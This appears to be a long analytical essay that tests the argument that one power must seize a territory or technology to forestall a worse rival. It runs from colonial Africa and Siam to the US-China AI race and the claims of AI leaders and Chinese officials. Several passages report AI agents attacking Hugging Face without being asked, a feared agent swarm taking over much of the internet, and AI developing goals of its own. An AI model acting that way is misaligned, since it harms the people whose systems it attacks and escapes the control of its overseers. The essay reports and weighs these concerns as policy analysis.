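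This is good evidence that Crown rule was better for the Tswana than company rule, since the three rulers knew the company's record and made concessions to avoid its rule. But both options were British, so their choice is not evidence that British rule was better than German or Boer rule would have been. Their preference for the Crown over the company fits the evidence from the Congo, where company land and the land next to it differed greatly even though both were under the same king.

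Other requests for protection are weaker evidence. Mwanga accepted a company flag when he had lost his throne and needed guns to get it back. In 1897 he rebelled against the British, who exiled him to the Seychelles. The Duala kings had asked for British protection before they signed with the Germans, so their treaty does not show that they preferred German rule.

Suppose the king of Orvane asks the Blue empire for protection because he hears that the Red empire's army is at the pass. He has shown that he prefers Blue to Red, but he might prefer to be left alone by both. If Blue's consul told him about the army, even his preference for Blue may be based on a lie. He also speaks only for himself, and his subjects may have more to fear from him than from either empire.

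Even a vote can leave out the option that people want most. In February 1961 the United Nations held a plebiscite in the southern part of British Cameroon. According to Mabeu and Pongou, most people there wanted to stay under British trusteeship until they could become independent, but Britain thought the territory too poor to survive alone. The ballot offered only union with Nigeria or with the former French Cameroon. A majority chose the former French Cameroon, but the result doesn't show that they preferred this union to a state of their own.

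### Ethiopia and Siam

The forestalling argument also depends on the comparison with independence that border studies leave out. Taking a territory helps its people only if *p* × *R* > *O*, where both harms are measured against independence. At best, a border study estimates *R* − *O*. If that difference is 4, the harms might be 5 and 1, and taking the territory helps if the chance of the rival coming is above 20%. They might also be 20 and 16, and then the chance has to be above 80%. Nobody can tell which without some idea of how people would have lived if both empires had stayed away.

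Siam, now Thailand, is one of the few places where we can partly observe what happened when no empire took over. Under foreign pressure, it signed treaties from 1855 that capped its import duties and exempted foreigners from its courts. It lost what is now Laos to France, mostly in 1893, and four Malay states to Britain in 1909. But it kept its own government, which built railways and created modern ministries under King Chulalongkorn. In 1905 that government finished abolishing slavery, a goal that European governments often gave as a reason for ruling other countries.

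Ethiopia's record is more mixed. In 1889 Emperor Menelik signed a treaty whose Italian text made the country an Italian protectorate, while the Amharic text only allowed him to use Italy as a diplomatic go-between. He renounced the treaty, and in March 1896 his army defeated the Italians at Adwa. But he was also conquering the Oromo, Wolayta and other peoples to the south. In 1891 he had told the European powers that if distant nations were going to divide Africa, he would not stand by as a spectator. Many people died in his conquests, and his soldiers lived off the labour of the conquered. Slavery survived in Ethiopia into the 1930s.

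Ethiopia and Siam do not show what would have happened in places like the Congo basin, where many communities had no large state to defend them. Both countries stayed independent partly because they already had strong governments, which would have helped their people in other ways too. Siam also benefited from the rivalry between its colonial neighbours, Britain and France. Britain did not want to share a border with France in the middle of Siam, and in 1896 the two powers agreed to keep their troops out of its central river valley.

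## How is the argument made about AI and China?

Americans who make the forestalling argument about AI nearly always name China as the rival, and they have stated more of the premises than Ferry did. Most of their reasoning had been published by the end of 2024.

### Four statements from 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected superintelligence soon afterwards. In a chapter titled "The Free World Must Prevail", he argued that superintelligence would decide wars, much as better technology had let an American-led coalition crush Iraq's large army in 1991. He also thought a dictator could use it to police a whole population without relying on human soldiers who might turn against him. He believed China could still catch up by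 stealing American research and building power plants faster than the United States. Aschenbrenner supplied three of the premises: China is coming, its rule would be worse, and whoever arrives first can shut everyone else out.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, stated the necessity premise a month later in the *Washington Post*. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would shape AI or authoritarian governments would, and that there was "no third option". He was open to an international agency for AI, like the one that inspects nuclear sites. He presented this agency as part of the democratic option, though it might have been the beginning of a third.

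In October, Amodei proposed a way to make a lead last in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep the chips from its adversaries. It would then use the threat of its military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI. More and more countries would join, until its adversaries did better by giving up the competition. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which the democracies kept the kind of advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. The plan was also supposed to benefit ordinary Chinese people. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) describes its later stages, in which AI would defeat censorship and Chinese citizens would bring about democratic reform themselves.

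That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used the argument to support its leading recommendation, that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The name refers to the American effort to build the atomic bomb. AI companies would get multiyear government contracts, and the Pentagon would give AI its highest procurement priority.

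### The White House and Meta

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, argued that the United States should win because the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. This is only partly a forestalling argument, because those benefits, like Ferry's coaling harbours, would be worth having even if the rival were friendly.

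By September 2026 Trump was using China as a reason not to slow AI development. In Ireland on the 13th he suggested that winning would help with the risks of AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). On the 26th he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and compared the fear of AI to other supposed hoaxes, including climate change. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) also quotes his reason for refusing to cooperate with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He had just finished a summit with Xi Jinping at which the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, so he was not refusing all cooperation.

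Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has used the argument against regulation at home, implying that American lawmakers are among those who might let China win. On 10 August 2026 he published a 6,500-word essay alongside a new family of open-weight models, and complained of American restrictions that help "foreign labs" (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). He wrote that American communities would be richer and safer if "America and its allies lead in AI" (The Nightly, *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*). He also thought infrastructure was harder to build in the United States than in China.

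### The argument at full strength

The most complete recent statement of the argument is *2028*, a policy paper that Anthropic published in May 2026. It covers all four premises and gives reasons for most of them.

Anthropic supports the rival premise by arguing that China is the only country besides the United States with talented, well-funded laboratories working at the frontier, and that its government wants to lead. A shortage of compute, the advanced chips used to train and run AI, holds those laboratories back. They have stayed close by getting around American export controls and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies could catch up with or overtake American ones if the US government closes neither route.

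Anthropic's best point is about the comparison premise, and it is that AI may replace the people who enforce authoritarian rule. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse, take bribes or change sides. Leopold's rubber companies could not have run the Congo without thousands of armed sentries, and a ruler who needed no sentries would not have had to fear their disobedience. Anthropic cites the Chinese government's use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang as an early version of this replacement. It also fears for people in other countries, because China exports surveillance technology to other autocrats and its army is already buying AI.

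The paper supports the effect premise with an argument about chips. Better chips let researchers run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and AI systems increasingly do some of the research. An advantage in compute could therefore grow. Anthropic thinks that if the United States acts now, it may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead".

The company addresses the necessity premise less directly. It supports talks with China on safety, but thinks they would go best when the United States has a large advantage. It therefore treats a lead as a condition for a good agreement rather than an alternative to one. This position is coherent, and diplomats often want to bargain from strength, but it assumes that the side that is behind will accept poor terms instead of delaying talks until it catches up.

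The full argument is that China's government is determined to have the most powerful AI, mainly lacks chips, and would use AI to make repression easy and permanent and to threaten other countries. On this view, democracies can keep China behind by denying it chips and building faster, and they have no better way to get it to agree to acceptable terms. These claims deserve to be taken seriously, and a person can hold all of them without being hostile to the Chinese people or careless about the dangers of AI.

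In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the United States is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Advocates give very different answers to these questions.

### Three meanings of "lead"

**Staying somewhat ahead.** Zuckerberg told Bloomberg in July 2024 that a lead of five or ten years over China was not a "reasonable goal", but that a perpetual lead of six or eight months was, The Express Tribune reported. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, call this kind of contest an indefinite race. It has no finish line, either side can recover from falling behind, and the gap at any given moment is what matters. Their example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914. They worry that if China drew level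 but expected to fall behind again, Xi might attack Taiwan before the chance passed.

A lead of a few months in AI can be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model good at finding software flaws. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's government could have used the same flaws to break into American systems before anyone fixed them.

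But the police in Xinjiang would get an equivalent model six or eight months later. So the argument about automated repression, the most disturbing part of the case, gives little support to staying somewhat ahead. The lead mostly benefits people whose computers and armies it protects. Anthropic would answer that the leading countries also set the rules and norms for AI, but it is hard to see why American norms would restrain the Chinese police.

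**A lead would leave time for safety.** Aschenbrenner wanted a comfortable margin over China partly so that American companies could slow down at the dangerous moment and make their systems safe. Anthropic argues in *2028* that if the two countries are nearly level in AI, companies will feel pressure to release models without proper checks, and governments will hesitate to regulate.

This version requires some premises that the first does not. AI must be dangerous whoever builds it, a few extra months must be enough to make it safer, and the rival must be likely to take less care. Most importantly, whoever is ahead must be willing to give up some of the lead. A president who regards the fear of AI as a hoax has no reason to do that for safety, and in his September remarks Trump treated the lead as something to keep in full.

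The argument also depends on how large the American lead is and how much of it safety rules would use up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six or seven months behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the safety rules people are proposing would reduce the United States' advantage by perhaps 1% or 2%. If that is right, the United States could adopt them and keep most of even a modest lead, so the China argument is a poor reason to reject ordinary safety rules. It is a stronger objection to a long pause by the United States alone, which could use up the whole lead.

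**Gaining a decisive strategic advantage** is the meaning closest to the colonial one, because the winner would shut everyone else out. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces Joe Biden's restrictions on chip sales partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" suggests the same belief, as does a remark by his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, that if China led, "nothing else would matter".

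If the AI race has a finish line, even a small chance of losing is alarming, but the argument then needs much more demanding premises. AGI or superintelligence has to give its owner dominance before anyone else finishes a similar system. The owner has to be willing to use that dominance to stop the others, by force or the threat of it, and has to keep control of its own AI. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control a system powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

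An advocate of a small American lead only has to show that China would do more harm with the better models than the United States would, but an advocate of a decisive lead also has to show that American dominance would be better than a world in which neither country dominates. Most of the world's people live in neither country and have reason to ask whether it would be.

The same advocate can move between these meanings without noticing. In *2028*, Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. Yet it also describes a closing window in which to secure a lead that grows by itself. The two statements are compatible if the lead is large and lasting but not final. Still, a reader frightened by the thought of permanent Chinese supremacy may support a policy that would delay Chinese companies by only a year or two.

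### The careful company

AI companies used a version of the argument against each other before most of them used it against China. On 25 May 2015 Altman suggested what became OpenAI in an email to Elon Musk, which became public through a lawsuit Musk later brought. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, nine years before the commission in Washington did, and wanted the technology to belong to the world through a nonprofit.

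Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. In his email, Altman gave the rival premise and the conclusion but did not explain what was wrong with Google. Musk gave a reason in 2016, when he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because he thought its leaders wanted one mind to rule the world. In September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, applied the same reasoning to Musk. They told him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a mistake to give him enough control to become a dictator.

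OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with another careful project, and to help it, if that project came close to building AGI first. This follows from the comparison premise, since there is no reason to forestall someone who would do the job as well as you. People who make forestalling arguments usually leave this conclusion out.

By 2021 several OpenAI researchers, alarmed at how fast the company was moving, had left to found Anthropic. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023 as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google. OpenAI itself had been founded by people who distrusted Google. Each group may have been right about the company it was worried about, but each added another company to the race.

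Anthropic usually defends its existence as a bet that, since powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have companies that care about safety among the leaders. Amodei has since given a fuller explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published on 30 November. He says that Anthropic's founders hoped to start a "Race to the Top", in which the company would show that careful practices were possible and publish its safety methods, and competition for staff and customers would push other companies to copy them. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practices.

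He denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". If so, Anthropic's rationale is not quite a forestalling argument, because it depends on influence rather than on keeping anyone else out. Anthropic could be a good influence even if every other company built the same systems.

Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the others, but that being ahead also "accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can race to the top, and is encouraging others to do both. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much safety the others copy and how much speed they add. Amodei's evidence is mostly his own observation of recruits, and he has an obvious interest in the answer.

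In a January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he listed AI companies themselves as the next risk after authoritarian governments, though he called it "somewhat awkward" for someone in his job to say so. He has at least not claimed that a careful company can, by definition, be trusted.

### Did Amodei change his mind?

In 2024 Amodei wanted the democracies to build AI quickly, so his call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down looks like a reversal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much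 of the internet.

He proposes three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The possible agreements with China range from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express.

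Amodei says that the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks extra time would be valuable because today's models are worth studying. He has changed his mind about the benefits of slowing down, but he is no less worried about China. In Part 2 he still calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants to keep the export controls.

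An invented example shows how he can keep the premises but reach a different conclusion. Suppose the harm from China getting there first is 10. If American companies race, China has a 10% chance of winning, and an American win does harm of 5 because the systems are badly tested. The average harm is 5.5. If they slow down, China's chance rises to 20%, but the harm from an American win falls to 2. The average harm is then 3.6. With these numbers, slowing down remains the better choice until China's chance of winning reaches about 44%. Someone who expects a slowdown to let China win will still want to race, and so will someone who thinks American AI is already safe.

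Amodei still makes the argument, but he has revised it. He has moved from wanting a lasting advantage towards wanting a lead that can be deliberately used up. He is also more open to agreement with China, although he wants to negotiate while the United States keeps its advantage in chips.

*The New Indian Express* objects that he wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Both could happen if export controls slowed China more than the new rules slowed American companies. His plan therefore depends heavily on the controls, and if they work badly, he has to choose between safety and the lead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he accepts this limit and thinks the lead over China constrains how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

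Anthropic has begun to give up a little of its own lead. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American company delayed by six weeks and China did not slow at all, the delay would use up between 12% and 23% of that lead. Amodei also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successor.

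Some critics think Amodei has kept too much of the old argument. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, answered Part 2 by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not explain what should then be done about China, which on his account would keep building AI.

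## Is China racing, and would a Chinese lead be worse?

When Americans say that China is racing them, they may mean that it wants to build superintelligence first. Or they may mean only that China would have it soon after the United States, or would get there alone if American companies stopped. China could be a rival in this second sense without trying to be first. Suppose a power called Red has no plan to reach the territory of Orvane before its rival, Blue, but Red's merchants follow every road that Blue builds and arrive six months later. If Blue stops building, whether Red still reaches Orvane depends on whether it can build roads itself.

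### What Chinese companies and officials want

Several Chinese companies say openly that they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI was his company's destination. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, told a company conference that AGI would be only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Other companies now talk about recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the notion "a very plain idea". To the blogger, these companies seem to have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

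Executives everywhere use grand aims to recruit engineers and raise money, so these statements are weak evidence of the government's plans. Some of China's technologists don't share those aims. Kai-Fu Lee, who used to run Google's and Microsoft's operations in China, asked at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, "What is the grand prize of AGI?" He was sceptical of the Silicon Valley view that the winner takes all, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s Xi Touts Open-Source AI and Takes a Swipe at U.S. Dominance*.

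The Chinese government mostly talks about putting AI to use. The state news agency, Xinhua, summed up Xi's speech at the same conference in a commentary, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), which covers open innovation, safety, cultural diversity and global governance but never mentions AGI or superintelligence. At home, the government promotes "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI throughout the economy. *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (ECNS, 2026) reports that the Communist Party's proposals for the five-year plan that runs to 2030 list AI for robots and other machines as one of several new sources of growth, alongside hydrogen, nuclear fusion and 6G. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who care most about widespread use that they can monitor and steer.

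The state is also spending heavily. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, over five years to companies throughout the AI supply chain. A year later Xi called for a "whole-of-nation" effort to break the bottlenecks in Chinese technology. But he also warned provincial governments against reckless spending, because earlier enthusiasm had left data centres with idle computing power, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip that same month, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. Beijing would probably have let them buy the chips if it expected superintelligence in a year or two.

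Since late 2025, superintelligence has come up more often in official Chinese publications, usually as a danger. In its 2025 safety framework, the cyberspace regulator wrote that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, replicate itself and compete with people for control. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, printed a dialogue on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence (Peng and Zeng 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers took the article as only the journal's view, and it did not call for slowing AI development.

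A warning is weak evidence of restraint, because American executives have issued similar warnings while building as fast as they could. The word "superintelligence" has also become harder to interpret. *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". China's foreign ministry had already said that it "attaches importance" to his use of the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). A Chinese diplomat who uses the term with Americans may therefore mean only AI.

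The best evidence that China is racing comes from its security officials. In September 2026 a senior official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Engineers at Chinese laboratories said they were still months or more behind, and some thought an existential threat was too distant to worry about. Neither they nor their regulators planned to slow down. The state-run Global Times took the same line in *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, which ridiculed an American columnist for predicting that China would panic about AI and restrict its own companies. China clearly means to compete, but countries can compete over chips, factories and exports without trying to reach superintelligence first.

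Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a US-China AI race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote him with approval and conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", although it might start if Americans behave as though it already has. They note that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. There has been some secrecy, though. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a report that China had told its leading AI researchers and executives not to travel to the United States. It also quotes a passage that calls the race a fiction and says the companies really racing towards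 AGI are mostly American and competing with each other.

Ó hÉigeartaigh may be right about who promoted the story, but that does not make it false, just as Clemenceau's point about Ferry's motives did not settle what Italy would have done in Tunis. Rendall and colleagues say they are judging China's public conduct, and a secret programme could look much the same from outside. Still, the public record shows fairly consistently that some Chinese companies badly want AGI and that the government wants a strong, self-sufficient AI industry. There is little sign that the government has organised a sprint to superintelligence.

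### How far behind are Chinese models?

China's capabilities are much easier to measure than its aims, because its companies release models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one index, on which every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

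Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, had averaged only four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. That figure covers a shorter and more recent period and compares types of model rather than countries. The latest estimate of the national gap is a little larger, at six to seven months. Ahmed (2026) reported this Epoch estimate in late November in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, adding that the gap might grow to nine months, partly because American companies were cracking down on the distillation of their models.

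Other measures give different results. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July a Beijing company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one popular ranking and cost 40% less. The headline was too strong, because Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship the month before.

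An October estimate suggested an even smaller gap. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst's calculation that the top Chinese models scored 3% below their American rivals, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's best score on the test was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4, though only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. A 3% difference in scores cannot be converted into months, because when two models both get most of an exam right, their scores are close even if one is much better at harder work.

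Public tests may also overstate how capable Chinese models are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two. It is cautious about explaining the private results because private testers often use outside hosting firms, which may run the Chinese models badly.

Half a year is a reasonable estimate of the gap, though it could be closer to a year. Western observers have misjudged it in both directions. DW says that China was until recently up to five years behind at the top end, so its progress has surprised anyone who relied on that figure. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points to evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress.

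### Soon after the United States, or without it?

With a lag of six months, China would probably have superintelligence soon after the United States did, unless AI began to improve itself so fast that six months meant a huge gap in capability. It is much less certain that China would develop superintelligence without the United States, because Chinese companies depend on American chips and learn from American models.

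The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China and makes about 50 times as much, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. By the end of 2027, American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's total AI computing power. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

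Researchers estimate that China's computing power alone would put it about 13 months behind, twice the actual gap. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to distillation. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated that distillation closes about half the gap. The presenter who cites these figures thinks the United States should be willing to slow down for safety, and the figures suit her argument. Anthropic also has reason to stress them, because it wants tighter controls on China. The chip shortage is well documented, but estimates of distillation's contribution are rougher.

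The figure of 13 months is an estimate of how far China would trail American companies that kept advancing, so it does not show how long China would take to catch up if they stopped. In that case, Chinese companies would probably match the best American models within a year. After that they would have no better models to copy and would have to find out for themselves what works, with far fewer chips. They would still have excellent engineers, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number of them stay there.

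So the rival premise is weak if it means that China would overtake the United States during a pause of a few months. It is much stronger for a halt of many years, because nothing suggests that Chinese companies would give up.

### The German bomb, the missile gap and the Soviet bomb

Americans have faced similar questions about a rival's technology before, and the archives later showed how well they had answered them.

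In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. He had good reasons to worry. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and it had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized in Czechoslovakia. But by 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and the scientists continued with a small programme, mainly to build a reactor. America's Manhattan Project was only then becoming a large industrial effort. By a common estimate it cost about a thousand times as much as the German programme.

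The Allies learned how little the Germans had achieved only in November 1944, when an American intelligence mission found German papers in Strasbourg. The German reactor had still not worked when Germany surrendered. The fear of a German bomb was therefore mistaken, but nobody in Washington could have known that in 1942, and few people would dispute that it would have been worse for Hitler to have the bomb. The Americans continued their project after the Strasbourg discovery, and some of the scientists later regretted their part in it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* concludes that a government building AGI should put serious effort into finding out how far its rival has got, for instance by using electricity-grid data to track how much power Chinese data centres consume.

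The missile gap is a less forgivable mistake. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence agencies judged that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, analysts with photographs from the first spy satellites had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four, while the United States had dozens.

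The analysts had calculated how many missiles Soviet industry could build if the government made it a priority. But the first Soviet missile was clumsy and expensive, and Khrushchev chose to wait for a better one. People who infer from China's engineers and power stations that it is racing to build superintelligence risk the same error. When DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. The comparison also fits in a way he may not have intended, because Sputnik was a real achievement that led Americans to expect hundreds of missiles that did not exist.

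American intelligence made the opposite mistake with the Soviet atomic bomb. On 20 September 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union had already tested one three weeks earlier. Spies had passed on the American design, and Soviet scientists copied it closely. The historian David Holloway thinks that espionage saved them a year or two, so they would have succeeded by about 1952 without it.

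China today looks most like the Soviet Union of 1949 in capability, as a strong follower that closes the gap partly by copying the leader. The evidence about its aims is more like the evidence in the missile gap, because the people raising the alarm rely heavily on what China could do. China's position in AI is much easier to observe than either Soviet programme was, since its companies publish their models and a hidden project would need a great many chips. The three famous cases show that sensible people with secret intelligence have both badly overestimated and badly underestimated a rival, but they can't show how often such alarms are right.

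### Would Chinese control be worse?

People in China already live with their own government's AI, and would whichever country led. On 26 November 2026 Fu Xiaoqiang, the head of a think tank tied to the Chinese security services, proposed a national network that would use AI to detect threats in real time by combining data from government bodies and industries. According to Hoje Macau's *Responsável defende uso de IA para conter riscos* (2026), it would look for threats in technology, computing, finance and biology. Any government might want early warning of a cyberattack or an epidemic, but Fu also counts "narratives" among the sources of new risks and wants stronger Party leadership over national security. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, lists threats to Party rule among the dangers of AI. They could easily use the same network to watch critics of the government.

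China also requires chatbots to echo the Party's positions. If Chinese models became the world's standard, a student in Jakarta who asked one about the Tiananmen Square massacre might get the Party's answer or none at all. Open weights make this less serious because anyone with the skill can retrain the model, though most people use a model as it comes. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a retrained version of a DeepSeek model that would discuss such subjects.

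In 2019 Steven Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counted 63 countries that used AI surveillance technology from Chinese firms and 32 that used American technology, so the difference is one of degree. The same year the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei employees had helped the Ugandan police break into the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. Huawei denied it.

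A Chinese lead would probably be worse for people like Wine, for the Taiwanese, and for Americans and their allies, whose computers and armed forces would be more exposed. It might be better for a small company in Nairobi that wants good, cheap AI. The company can download an open Chinese model and keep running it whatever happens between governments, whereas the Trump administration temporarily blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos in 2026 on national security grounds. This advantage may not last, because a Chinese company that took the lead might have less reason to give its work away. Alibaba already keeps some of its best models, such as Qwen3-Max, on its own servers.

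It is hard to say which country would be more careful with dangerous AI. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, told Mint that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society as American ones, which supports the comparison premise. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company, and Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. If people lost control of superintelligence altogether, the nationality of the company that built it would make little difference.

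### An American monopoly

Those comparisons assume that both countries still have powerful AI and one is somewhat ahead. If the lead is decisive, the character of the winner's government matters far more, because nobody outside could restrain it.

Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would let a dictator rule forever. Rendall and colleagues accept that fear as reasonable but reply that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. Soldiers, police and officials partly restrain an American president because they can refuse unlawful orders. The AI that Anthropic expects to replace China's enforcers could replace these Americans too, and a court would then have trouble enforcing a ruling against a president who controlled the AI. The difference between the two countries is large today, but it could therefore shrink in the situation where a lead would matter most.

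Defenders of an American lead can answer that the two countries' different starting points still matter. The United States has independent courts, elections, a free press and several competing AI companies. A would-be American dictator would have to overcome all those institutions before the AI was powerful enough to make them irrelevant. China has a single party that already censors its critics. This is a good answer, and it makes an American monopoly much less frightening than a Chinese one. But it is incomplete, because the law has to keep the AI out of one person's hands, and the United States has few laws written for that purpose. Trump said in September 2026 that a smart president was all that was needed to rein in AI, according to a *New York Times* report that Rendall and colleagues cite.

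The case for seeking an American monopoly depends partly on how dangerous that monopoly would be. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of a lasting dictatorship over much of the world is 10% if neither country dominates, 20% under an American monopoly and 90% under a Chinese one. Seeking an American monopoly then reduces the danger if China would otherwise have more than a 12.5% chance of gaining its own. Someone who trusts American institutions less, and puts the danger of an American monopoly at 50%, would still think a Chinese one much worse, but should want an American one only if China's chance is above 50%. The calculation assumes that the American attempt would succeed, which makes the case for trying look stronger than it is.

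### What people in other countries think

Pollsters have not asked people directly whether they would rather live with an American or a Chinese lead. The closest evidence is Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), which covers adults in 25 countries, but not China. The table gives the median across those countries.

| Who would regulate AI | Trust it to do so effectively | Do not |
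|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

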